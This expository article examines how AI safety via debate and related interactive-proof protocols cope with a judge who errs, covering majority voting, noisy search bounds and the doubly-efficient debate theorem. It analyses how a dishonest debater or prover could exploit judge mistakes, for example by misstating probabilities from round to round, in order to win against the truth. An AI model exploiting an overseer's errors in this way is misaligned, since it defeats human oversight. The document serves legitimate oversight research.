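# How much judge error debate and interactive-proof protocols can tolerate

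## Debate with a judge who makes mistakes

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a weaker judge, who may be a human or a smaller model, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They based it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and left that claim to be tested by experiment. The first proofs that honesty wins these debates assumed a judge who never makes mistakes. Human judges do make mistakes, and so do models that imitate them, so the usefulness of those proofs depends on how much judge error they can tolerate.

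Both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Debater A proposes Alaska and debater B proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge can change sides after every statement without harm, because at each point one debater has an incentive to supply the missing fact. Debate makes up for a judge's ignorance in this way, but if the judge still gets the last and simplest question wrong, no further statement follows to correct the mistake.

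### The formal game

To prove anything about the game one needs a judge simple enough to reason about. Irving and colleagues put in the human's place an algorithm H, which reads a statement q and, within a time polynomial in its length, returns 1 for true or 0 for false. If a debater may add a supporting document x, the judge can settle every question for which some x makes H return 1 (the class NP). An opponent's reply y makes the test harder, for now x has to stand up to every possible y. Further rounds alternate in the same way, and with perfect play A wins exactly when

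∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when A has an opening statement such that, whatever B replies, A has a good answer, and so on to the end. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, and the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation runs.

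Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can check a large claim. A states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and B names that half. A splits that half the same way, B chooses again, and after a hundred rounds a single number remains, which H tests. H does only some addition and one primality test to judge a claim about roughly 10³⁰ numbers.

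Researchers studied competition between untrusted experts before it was used in AI. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, compared it to a court in which two lawyers know the case thoroughly and a judge with little time has to get the facts out of them. They already had a PSPACE result, in which two advisers who disagree about who wins a game play it against each other, and the loser must have lied. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, credits Feige and Kilian (1997) with showing that competing provers who talk to the verifier in private can settle every problem solvable in exponential time, but only problems in PSPACE when each prover gets one question and gives one answer. In the 1990 paper, the advice is noisy but the verifier's own checks never fail, and H never fails in the 2018 theorem either.

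*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives definitions that come closer to a human judge. It models the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. A stochastic oracle draws a fresh, independent answer each time, even to a repeated question. The debaters are called provers, and they are powerful and untrusted. The verifier is a simple procedure that runs the protocol, consults the oracle and announces the verdict. The provers may consult the oracle too. In practice, a trained model answers the provers' queries by predicting what a person would say, whereas each query by the verifier takes a person's time.

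Two numbers, completeness and soundness, describe how good a protocol is. Let A argue for a claim and B against it. The protocol has completeness c if, whenever the claim is true, A can win with probability at least c by following the prescribed strategy, whatever B does. It has soundness s if, whenever the claim is false, B can keep the probability of acceptance at s or less by following the prescribed strategy, whatever A does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. The protocols reach c = 1 and s = 0 with an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

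By a 1992 theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but only when the computation has an explicit mathematical description, so the theorem fails when the computation uses a black box. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) trace the theoretical interest in debate to this failure, because adding a competing prover restores much of what is lost.

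Another device is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020. The verifier or a debater questions a separate copy of A or B that cannot coordinate its answers with the original. With language models, one can run a second copy or delete the earlier messages from the context. A liar's story must then agree with the answers of copies that do not know what the dispute is about, much as when detectives interview two suspects in separate rooms.

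### A thousand steps and one question

Suppose A defends a conclusion with an argument of 1,000 numbered steps, each of which rests on at most two earlier steps or on premises that everyone accepts. A writes out the whole argument. B either accepts it or points to one step, say number 612. The verifier shows the judge step 612 and the steps it cites, and asks whether step 612 follows from them. A wins if the judge answers yes, and otherwise B wins.

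With a perfect judge this works. If every step follows from those it cites, truth passes down the chain to the conclusion, and B has nothing to point to. If the conclusion is false, there must be a first false step somewhere. Everything it cites is true, so it does not follow, and B names it. (B must of course be able to find it, which is not a small assumption when the argument is long and A has taken care to hide the flaw.)

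The saving is plain: one judgement in place of a thousand. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count it in bits. For a computation made up of s elementary logical steps, they show that the verifier need read no more than log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. Ten bits are enough for B to name one step in a thousand, and three more give A's value for that step and for its two inputs. For a million steps the total is 23. (They call the pointing itself "cross-examination", which is a second use of the word.)

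If the judge answers any such question wrongly with probability p = 0.01, independently each time, and B's choice of step is unrelated to the mistakes, then a true claim wins with probability 0.99 and a false one with probability 0.01. A judge with the same error rate could instead read all 1,000 steps and accept only if every one passes. That judge would make ten mistakes on average and would accept a flawless argument with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000. The debate therefore saves time and also removes 999 of the 1,000 chances for error.

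But the verdict now depends on a single answer, so it is wrong whenever that answer is wrong. With a thousand answers, a reader could notice that only a handful were negative and recheck those. The 1% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes that B does not know which questions the judge tends to get wrong, or does not steer the debate toward them.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper also had a judge that made mistakes. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had two debaters take turns revealing pixels, one defending the true digit and the other a false digit named beforehand. The honest side won 88.9% of the games. The tasks differ somewhat, because the classifier had to choose among ten digits on its own but only two in the debate. However, the liar got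 credit for the best of nine possible lies, which made the debate harder for the honest side. It is fair to conclude that a debate can be much more accurate than its judge is alone. But the liar still won about one game in nine, and the debaters could query the judge as often as they liked while planning their moves.

### Three kinds of mistake

An error rate by itself says little about what a protocol can survive. One also has to know how the errors are spread.

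Independent errors are mistakes drawn afresh each time the judge answers. A cashier who occasionally miscounts a bundle of banknotes makes errors of this kind, which can be corrected by counting again. The stochastic oracle models such errors mathematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras rely on this independence when they remark that running the protocol several times and taking the majority verdict can widen the gap between completeness and soundness.

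A judge who makes a persistent error repeats it whenever the same question is asked. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time, so a majority vote over ten of their answers is no more reliable than a single answer. Irving and colleagues worried about one such error, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. One remedy they suggest is a vote among several randomly chosen judges, which helps to the extent that the judges hold different mistaken beliefs but can't correct a mistake they all share.

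Adversarially placed errors fall wherever they do the most harm, within a stated limit. A proof that holds for the worst placement also holds for every other placement within that limit, so it is useful when nobody knows where the errors are, even if no adversary is choosing them. The limit is usually a fraction ε of the answers. In the small case, ε = 0.01 allows wrong answers on ten of the 1,000 steps, and one wrong answer is enough to decide the debate.

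These descriptions can overlap, since a judge's persistent errors may happen to fall where they do the most damage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras closed their paper by asking about two such mixtures: an oracle that errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, and one that errs arbitrarily on a randomly chosen set.

### Honest to the truth or honest to the judge

When the judge can err, an "honest" debater could mean one who reports what is true or one who reports what the judge would say. These are the same if the judge is perfect, and it is easy to mistake a theorem about the second kind of debater for a theorem about the first.

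Suppose step 612 in the earlier example reads "This study has no serious flaw in its method", which is true but which the judge would deny. If A writes this step, B points to it, the judge rejects it, and A loses with a sound argument. If A instead gives the judge's answer, it writes that the study is flawed and continues from there. A then wins if B points to the step, because the judge confirms it. Steps 613 to 1,000 now rest on a falsehood, and if the conclusion depends on that study, it may be the opposite of the truth.

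Most of the theorems use this second honest strategy. Their definition of completeness counts a claim as "true" if it would come out true when the judge answered every question in the argument, mistakes included. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and instructs A to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A excludes one study and must state how likely a human is to find the flaw in it, say 3/4. If B objects, the question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. A's number is a forecast of what the raters will say, so nobody has to know whether the study is in fact flawed.

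Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward the debater "who said the most useful true thing", which is honesty in the first sense. But each debater's reward is the judge's verdict, so when the judge is wrong, training favours the verdict over the truth. A protocol can therefore meet every guarantee in its theorem and still return a false answer. Protection against the judge's mistakes has to come from asking the judge again, or from an argument whose conclusion does not depend on the answers the judge gets wrong.

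### Three views of the problem

Researchers have taken three views of what to do about judge errors. The views differ on whether real judges' errors are independent and on who chooses what the judge is asked.

On the first view, the judge's errors are independent noise, and enough repetition removes them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras analyzed this case using a stochastic oracle and proved a theorem for a noisy judge.

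The second view allows a limited number of wrong answers in unknown places. Chen and colleagues developed it for computations whose output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their protocol, the verifier checks a random sample of the answers, so no opponent is needed. They consider the condition natural because human judgement is error-prone, so a result that a few altered answers would reverse means little, and because one can often add the necessary redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people.

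In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) hold the third view, that the protocol should refuse fragile arguments outright. They took the underlying idea, that a claim should break down into parts in a stable way, from a 2025 debate protocol. If A rests a claim on a bare majority of the literature, 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper overturns it, and B may win just by showing this. If two thirds of the papers support the claim, one bad paper does not overturn it, and a false claim of such support must contain many false parts for B to find. The argument of 1,000 steps does badly by this standard, even if every step is correct. If the conclusion needs all of the steps, a single wrong answer from the judge can overturn it, and B could object to the argument on that ground alone.

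## Independent errors and what repeated questions achieve

The case for treating a judge's errors as independent noise rests on how quickly a majority vote becomes more accurate as answers are added. If a judge answers wrongly one time in five, independently each time, the majority of 64 answers to the same question is wrong less than once in 100,000 times.

To see why, score each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0. The average of k scores is the share of wrong answers. Its expected value is p, and the majority goes wrong only if the share reaches one half, which means overshooting the expected value by at least 1/2 − p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often that can happen. For k independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2kt²). With t = 1/2 − p this gives

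chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − p)²).

At p = 0.2, every 13 additional answers cut this bound to less than a tenth of its previous value. The exponent contains the square of the margin 1/2 − p, so a judge with half the margin needs four times as many answers for the same bound. The bound somewhat overestimates the chance of a wrong majority. At p = 0.2, the exact chance is already below 1 in 100,000 with 41 answers.

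### From one question to a thousand

Suppose the verifier wants the judge's majority to be right on every step of the 1,000-step argument, with a total failure chance of 1%. The union bound tells the verifier how strict to be at each step. It states that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If each majority fails with probability at most 0.01/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, the sum is at most 1%. Solving Hoeffding's bound for k gives

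k ≥ ln(100,000) / (2(1/2 − p)²),

which is about 64 answers per step at p = 0.2 and about 2,303 at p = 0.45. For T steps and a total failure chance δ, the numerator becomes ln(T/δ). Length therefore adds only a logarithm to the cost of each step, and at p = 0.2 an argument of a million steps needs 103 answers per step instead of 64. The union bound also holds however the failures at different steps are related. The repeated answers to any one question have to be independent of each other, but errors on different questions may go together.

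If B points to step 612 and the verdict depends on that step alone, only one majority has to be right. The numerator is then ln(1/δ), which doesn't depend on T, so at p = 0.2, 26 answers are enough however many steps the argument has. This works because the judge's errors are not determined until after B points. B may know how the judge tends to err, but can't know which of the coming answers will be wrong. If the errors were fixed beforehand, B could look for a step on which the majority is wrong, and the verifier would again need all 1,000 majorities to be right.

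The verifier can save more by not fixing the number of answers in advance. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove a bound for a rule that was already folklore: keep asking, update the odds after each answer, and stop once one answer has probability at least 1 − δ. With a constant error rate, this means stopping when one answer leads by a set number of votes. The expected number of answers is at most

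(1/(1 − 2p)) × ⌈ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉,

where δ is now the failure chance for the single question and the brackets mean rounding up. At p = 0.2 and δ = 1/100,000, the required lead is nine votes and the average is 15 answers. Easy runs end early, and the verifier spends long runs only on questions where the answers happen to split.

The table gives the number of answers for a total failure chance of 1%.

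| Chance p of a wrong answer | All 1,000 steps, fixed vote: answers per step | All 1,000 steps, stopping at a lead: average per step | One disputed step, fixed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 15 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 144 | 35 | 58 |
| 0.45 | 2,303 | 580 | 922 |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model. Its system, MAKER, treats repeated outputs as independent samples and accepts the first candidate that leads by k votes. According to its scaling calculation, a practical value of k makes a flawless run of a million steps likely even when the model gets almost one step in ten wrong. This is consistent with the formula above, which again gives a lead of nine votes for p = 0.1, a million steps and a total failure chance of 1%. Each step then takes about eleven answers on average. Without voting, a model with that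 error rate would have no realistic chance of completing even a few hundred steps. This result is the strongest practical argument for the first view, as long as the samples are independent.

### Which conclusions pay for their length

Repeating every question the same number of times is simple but not always necessary. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied noisy decision trees, procedures that ask about hidden bits one at a time, choose each question based on earlier answers, and then announce a result. Each answer is wrong independently, with probability at most some constant below one half. Repeating each question and taking a majority vote turns any procedure of d questions into one that uses on the order of d log(d/δ) questions and keeps the probability of a wrong result caused by noise below δ. The paper shows that some problems require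 this logarithmic factor, while others have a cleverer procedure that avoids it.

| Problem | Questions without errors | Questions with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| OR: is any of N bits a 1? | N | N log(1/δ) |
| Threshold: are at least K of N bits 1? | N | N log(m/δ), with m the smaller of K and N − K |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even? | N | N log(N/δ) |
| Binary search among N sorted items | log N | log(N/δ) |

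The bounds in the last column are tight up to constant factors. With a perfect judge, OR and parity take the same number of questions, since either can depend on the last bit. When the judge can err, parity takes more questions than OR, by a factor that grows with N.

Computing parity takes many questions because one misread bit always reverses the result. Suppose N = 1,000 and p = 0.2, and the verifier asks about each bit four times. The chance that all four answers about a given bit are wrong is 0.0016, so we should expect this to happen for one or two of the 1,000 bits. When all four answers agree, the verifier can't tell whether they are right or wrong, so it has no reason to recheck those bits in particular. It can only ask more times about every bit, and the number of questions per bit has to grow with log N. Evans and Pippenger (1996) showed in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision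 Trees* that this growth is needed on average over all inputs, not just for a few unlucky ones.

With OR, the verifier can tell where more scrutiny is needed. The same is true of AND, which asks whether every bit is 1. Checking a 1,000-step argument is an AND question, because the argument is sound only if every step holds. At p = 0.2, the verifier can question each step until one answer leads by four votes. This takes between six and seven answers per step on average and gives the wrong result about once in 257 times. In a sound argument, about four good steps will fail this check by accident. The verifier questions those steps again, requiring a much larger lead, and clears them. If an argument has one bad step, that step passes the first check less than 0.4% of the time. The whole procedure takes about 6,700 answers, compared with 15,000 if every step has to reach a lead of nine.

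Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, build their algorithm in this way, with a quick check of everything followed by a closer look at a short list. They also prove that, when δ is small, no method can do better to leading order than

n ln(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)),

where n is the number of bits. The leading term comes to about 5,500 for the example. The denominator measures how much an average answer helps to tell a 1 from a 0, and it falls toward zero as p approaches one half.

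The factor log T in the earlier calculation comes from treating all steps alike. A 1991 theorem of Reischuk and Schmeltz shows that a verifier who fixes all the questions beforehand cannot avoid it. A verifier who can react to the answers avoids it when checking a finished argument, but not when each of the T answers must be right, as when counting exactly how many of 1,000 studies found an effect. Even so, reading everything carefully takes thousands of answers, while a debate over one step takes about seven. Most of that reduction comes from B pointing to the step, and only a small part from removing the logarithm.

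*Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) gives the exact leading term for thresholds at every K. When K is at most about half of n, the term is the expression above with ln(K/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). For 1,000 bits with K = 500, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, that is about 13,000 answers. The hard inputs in the 1994 proof have exactly K or K − 1 ones, as in the claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99.

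Gu, Li and Xu (2026) proved the first comparable bound for functions in general in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*. Every function needs at least a constant times I log I noisy questions, where I, the total influence, is the average number of bits in a random input that would each reverse the result if changed alone. In parity, changing any bit reverses the result, so I = N. In OR, a bit matters only when all the others are 0, which almost never happens on a random input, so I is close to zero and the bound is almost trivial. The bound can be loose for other functions, but it explains the contrast between these two. A conclusion takes many questions to establish with a noisy judge if changing a single answer would often reverse it.

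### Searching with noisy answers

Sometimes there is no opponent to point to the mistake, and the judge has to help find it. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 lines, and every running total is right up to the first mistake and wrong from there on. A perfect judge can locate the mistake in ten questions by saying whether the total is right at the middle line, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on. A judge who errs may send the search into the wrong half at the first question, which wastes the other nine answers. If each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.2, taking a majority vote over a fixed number of answers to each question, with a total failure chance of 1%, requires 39 answers for each of the ten questions, or 390 in total.

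Feige and colleagues avoid this by letting the search go backward, so that later answers can expose earlier mistakes and no single answer has to be nearly certain. At each stage the algorithm first checks that the target lies in the current range by comparing it with both ends. If the check fails, the algorithm treats this as a sign of an earlier mistake and returns to the larger range it came from. If the check succeeds, the algorithm compares the target with the midpoint and moves into one half. When only one place is left, the algorithm keeps checking it, and each success counts as a further step that a later failure would have to undo. Repeating each comparison a constant number of times makes each move go the right way with probability at least 2/3. After a number of moves proportional to log(N/δ), the algorithm is in the right place with probability at least 1 − δ.

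Gu and Xu give the exact cost to leading order:

(1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one noisy answer, in bits, not the total influence. A perfect answer carries one bit, and an answer with p = 0.2 carries about 0.28. The first term counts the answers needed to locate one item among n, and the second counts those needed to confirm the result against its neighbours on both sides. For 1,000 lines and a failure chance of 1%, the two terms add up to about 47 answers at p = 0.2, compared with 83 for voting with early stopping at each of the ten stages. Sorting with noisy answers also requires relatively few extra comparisons. For a long list with 10% errors, the optimal method needs about 2.28 times as many comparisons as sorting with perfect answers.

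Independence can easily be lost even when every error is fresh. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found a gap in a well-known 2008 proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim, and they repaired the result with a different argument. The 2008 proof treated the answers to questions asked within a certain stretch of the list as independent coin flips. But the algorithm chooses where to ask next based on the answers so far, so the answers in any given stretch are a selected group, and their number of errors need not follow the usual distribution. It would be easy to make the same mistake with a judge by counting only the answers that a debate happened to lead to.

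Real questions also differ in difficulty. A running total that is slightly off is harder to recognise than one that is off by a factor of ten. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a search in which the chance of a "yes" rises along a list of n items at an unknown rate, as when looking for the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. The chance may pass through the target level so gradually that neighbouring items are indistinguishable, so they accept any place where it is within ε of the target (ε here is a margin of probability, not a fraction of wrong answers). The number of samples needed grows as log n/ε². Plain repetition needs more by a factor of order log log n. Two algorithms from 2007 remove this factor in theory, but Gretta and Price estimate that they beat plain repetition only when n exceeds 10 to the power 10¹¹.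 Gretta and Price's own method beats plain repetition for lists of about a thousand items or more, and used 2.3 times fewer samples than it at n = 10⁹.

### The margin and the fresh draw

All of these results require a known upper bound on p that is below one half. If a verifier assumes p = 0.2 and therefore stops at a lead of nine votes, but the true value is 0.4, the wrong answer reaches that lead first about 2.5% of the time. About 25 of 1,000 steps will then come out wrong, instead of almost none. The bound matters more than the exact error rate, because the algorithms of Feige and colleagues still work if an adversary varies the rate from one answer to the next, as long as it never exceeds the bound.

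The limit has to hold for each question, not just on average. A judge can be right on 90% of questions overall and still give the wrong answer more often than not on a few of them, where voting makes a wrong result more likely. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a short proof of this. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share approaches its underlying probability, so if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the probability that it wins approaches 1. By Hoeffding's bound, if a judge errs 60% of the time on a question, the majority of 500 answers will be right less than once in 20,000 times, so an honest debater who loses such a vote would lose almost every rematch.

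The judge's errors must also be independent each time a question is repeated, as the theory of sorting shows. In a variant that Gu and Xu discuss, the algorithm may compare each pair of items only once, which is equivalent to having a judge who always repeats the same answer. No algorithm can then sort the whole list correctly with high probability, however much computing time it has. The best possible guarantee is that every item ends up within order log n positions of its correct place, and a fast algorithm from 2019 achieves this for error rates below 1/16.

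Suppose one judge has a 0.2 probability of error on every question, independently each time it is asked, while another always gives the same answer to the same question and is wrong on 10% of questions. The second judge is more accurate when each question is asked once. With a majority vote over 64 answers to each question, the first is almost perfect and the second is still wrong on 10%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which a model with lower single-call accuracy overtook another after voting. Its test requires only two responses to each of a set of questions with known answers. The first judge would be wrong both times on 4% of questions and the second on 10%, although the second makes fewer mistakes overall.

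Language models often resemble the second judge. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied planning tasks and found that in 24 of the 25 cases where one model's majority vote chose a wrong plan, an independent run chose the same wrong plan. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) ran a test on legal documents. Under a fixed procedure, one model answered each of 30 questions twelve times and never changed its answer to any question, so a vote could not have changed any of its decisions.

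## Doubly-efficient debate with a noisy judge

A majority vote can make the judge's answer to one question reliable, but whether the honest debater can win a whole debate also depends on how much computing it needs. The 2018 theorem of Irving, Christiano and Amodei gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest debater might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this weakness in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In their protocol, the honest debater runs in time polynomial in the length of the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier is efficient too, because the number of questions it puts to the judge need not grow with T, the number of steps in the argument.

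The model treats the argument as a computation by a machine M, which represents a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as the plan for reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. M runs for T steps and writes one bit at each. Some steps are mechanical. At others, M sends the oracle O a question of up to l bits and writes down the answer. The T bits form the transcript, and the last bit is M's conclusion. A claims that this bit is 1, and B disputes it. The model therefore covers only work that a person with enough patience could in principle have checked from beginning to end.

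### When the judge is consistent

Suppose first that O always gives the same answer to the same question. The protocol is then the same as the debate over step 612, with M's transcript as the argument. The verifier runs the disputed step itself if it is mechanical, and asks the judge if it is a question.

The 2023 theorem guarantees that the honest side always wins, and it also limits how much work each party does. An honest A produces the transcript by running M once, and an honest B finds any false step in the same way. Each of them takes time of order T log T. The verifier takes time of order l log T and asks a constant number of questions.

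Cross-examination saves the verifier reading time because, in this model, it lets the verifier look up single bits of the transcript and ignore the rest. Without cross-examination, the provers can repeatedly halve the computation, as in the prime-counting game, with A stating the full contents of M's memory at each midpoint. The verifier then has to read about log T snapshots of M's memory, each of which may be long, but it still asks the judge only a constant number of questions.

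The same methods work when A must find the solution as well as defend it. A first writes a proposed solution and an argument for it, and M becomes the procedure for checking them.

### A probability for every bit

This protocol fails when the judge's answers vary. Suppose step 612 asks whether a study has a clear flaw, and 70% of people would say yes. Neither answer is a mistake, so B has no error to identify, whichever bit A writes. A could write the answer that helps its case at every such step and produce a transcript that M could also have produced, but only with extremely low probability.

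Brown-Cohen and colleagues model each answer as two random draws, first of a person and then of that person's judgement. In their solution, A must commit to the probability of each answer and then cannot choose the answer itself. Each of the T rounds goes as follows.

1. A states a number p̂, which should equal the chance that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. A and B each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
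3. If the result is at most p̂, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B either lets the debate continue or aborts it on the ground that p̂ is wrong.

If B aborts, the verifier asks the judge the disputed question r times and compares the fraction of answers that are 1 with p̂. A wins if the two differ by less than 1/(4d), and otherwise B wins. The value of d is 150K, rounded up to a whole number, where K measures how sensitive M is to small errors. If B never aborts, the last bit of the transcript is the verdict.

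For example, let p̂ = 0.7, and let the two contributions be 0.62 and 0.81. Their sum is 1.43, which leaves a remainder of 0.43 modulo 1. This is below p̂, so the bit is 1. The remainder is uniform between 0 and 1 as long as one contribution is uniformly random and independent of the other, so one honest prover is enough to make the bit 1 with probability p̂. Cross-examination ensures this independence because each side gets a number from a separate copy of its opponent, which can't adapt its number to the other one. A must state p̂ before learning the remainder. Otherwise, whenever the remainder was close to p̂, A could choose the bit by moving p̂ slightly.

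An honest A computes p̂ by averaging many simulations of the judge. An honest B makes its own estimate the same way and aborts if the two estimates differ by at least 1/(2d).

### How small errors add up

A finite number of samples can't determine a probability exactly, so the protocol has to tolerate a small error in p̂ at every round. Over a long transcript, these errors can change the verdict. Suppose M accepts only if the judge says yes to all 1,000 steps of an argument, and the judge would say yes to each with probability 1. If A's estimates are too low by 1/1,000 at each step, the chance of acceptance falls from 1 to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In general, an error of order 1/T per step can change the chance of acceptance by an amount that does not shrink to zero as T grows.

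The effect of an error in the probabilities depends on what M does with the answers. If M picks one person at random from a population and reports that person's answer, an error of 1/1,000 in every probability changes the chance of a yes by at most 1/1,000. If M reports whether the number of yes answers among 1,000 people is odd, and all of them are certain to say no, the same error raises the chance of "odd" from 0 to about 0.43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that asking for such a parity is almost meaningless.

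They express the difference as a condition on M. A machine is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every problem x,

|P[M with O accepts x] − P[M with O′ accepts x]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

Any machine with T steps meets this condition with K of order T, so the condition is useful only when K is much smaller than T. The machine that asks one random person needs a K of only about 1. The machine that requires 1,000 yes answers needs K = 1,000 if the judge always says yes.

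Repeating questions can lower K. Suppose the judge errs with probability 0.2, and M asks about each of the 1,000 steps 65 times and takes the majority answer. A small change in the judge's error rate then has almost no effect. Larger changes eventually make the argument fail, and the worst ratio of effect to change is about 7, at an error rate of about 0.34. Repetition inside M therefore corrects independent mistakes and also makes the debate less sensitive to errors in the reported probabilities.

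### The theorem and its proof

A claim counts as true if M accepts with probability above 2/3, and false if that probability is below 1/3. For a K-Lipschitz machine M, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove (their Theorem 6.2) that the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The verifier asks the judge on the order of K² questions, and the honest provers need time of order K² T log T. The number of questions doesn't depend on T if K doesn't. If K is as large as the square root of T, the number of questions is of order T, and the protocol gives the verifier no real saving over reading the whole computation.

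Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this in the appendix to their preprint by tracking A's errors. With high probability, B's estimate in each round is within 1/(8d) of the judge's true probability, and so is the verifier's estimate if there is a dispute. If A is honest, its estimate is also within 1/(8d). The verifier's estimate then differs from A's by less than 1/(4d) and A wins the dispute, so a dishonest opponent gains nothing by aborting.

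Suppose B is honest and A misstates the probability. If A's figure is off by 3/(4d) or more, B notices and aborts, and the verifier rejects the figure. If it is off by less than 3/(8d), B almost never aborts. Between these thresholds, B may abort, and if it does, the verifier will almost certainly rule for B. Therefore, only errors smaller than 3/(4d) can remain in the transcript.

Because the coin is fair, the debate then runs just as M would run with a slightly different judge, whose probabilities are within 1/d of the real ones. The proof constructs this imaginary judge one round at a time, from the last round back to the first. By the Lipschitz condition, replacing the real judge with the imaginary one changes M's chance of accepting by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. The rest is bookkeeping. For a false claim, the chance of acceptance is at most

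1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5,

where the last two terms on the left allow for unlucky samples. For a true claim it is at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, which is above 3/5.

The definition of K can be too weak when M asks the same question more than once. It compares oracles that assign each question a single probability, but A states a new probability in every round. Suppose the judge is evenly split on a question, and M asks it a million times, adding 1 for each yes in an odd round and subtracting 1 for each yes in an even round. M accepts if the total exceeds 262, which happens about 30% of the time, so the claim is false. A change in the judge's probability affects odd and even rounds alike and largely cancels out, so K = 1 satisfies the definition. But A can report a probability 1/600 too high in odd rounds and 1/600 too low in even ones. The expected total rises to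 about 1,667, M accepts more than 99% of the time, and no single error is large enough for an honest B to abort. To prevent this, K has to cover errors that vary from round to round, which would put it in the hundreds for this machine. One way to ensure that it does is to include the whole transcript so far in every question, so that no question occurs twice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language in which software checks each step of a mathematical argument. In the code posted with Irving's (2023) announcement, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, each player receives the whole transcript so far in every round, and a random draw that neither player controls replaces the joint coin. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, its entry in the Lean package index Reservoir, the proof covers the protocol's correctness and number of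 oracle queries, but not its memory use. It applies the Lipschitz condition to one problem at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper a baby step. The Lean proof makes a mathematical error very unlikely, but it doesn't test whether people answer like a stochastic oracle.

### Twenty million answers

A number of questions "of order K²" sounds small when K is small, but the constants in the paper are large. The verifier takes

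r = 192 d² ln 100

samples at the disputed step. With K = 1, d is 150, so A's figure has to match the verifier's to within 1/600, and r is about 19.9 million. In the caffeine example, where A forecasts that 3/4 of raters will see a flaw, A loses the dispute if the share falls outside the range from 74.83% to 75.17%. Each honest prover also simulates the judge about 50 million times per round when T = 1,000, although a trained model might be able to state the probability directly.

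Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof simple, so these figures are not estimates of what a debate would require in practice. The constants in the Lean version are different, and they advise readers to trust those in case of doubt. Replacing the inequality they use with Hoeffding's sharper bound reduces the 19.9 million to 3.3 million. With d = 30 instead of 150, the same proof gives a completeness of about 0.61 and a soundness of about 0.43, and the verifier needs about 133,000 samples.

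The factor d² is harder to avoid. The verifier needs on the order of d² samples to distinguish two probabilities that differ by 1/d when neither is close to 0 or 1, just as halving the margin in a majority vote quadruples the number of answers needed. A machine with K = 10 therefore needs a hundred times as many samples at the disputed step as one with K = 1.

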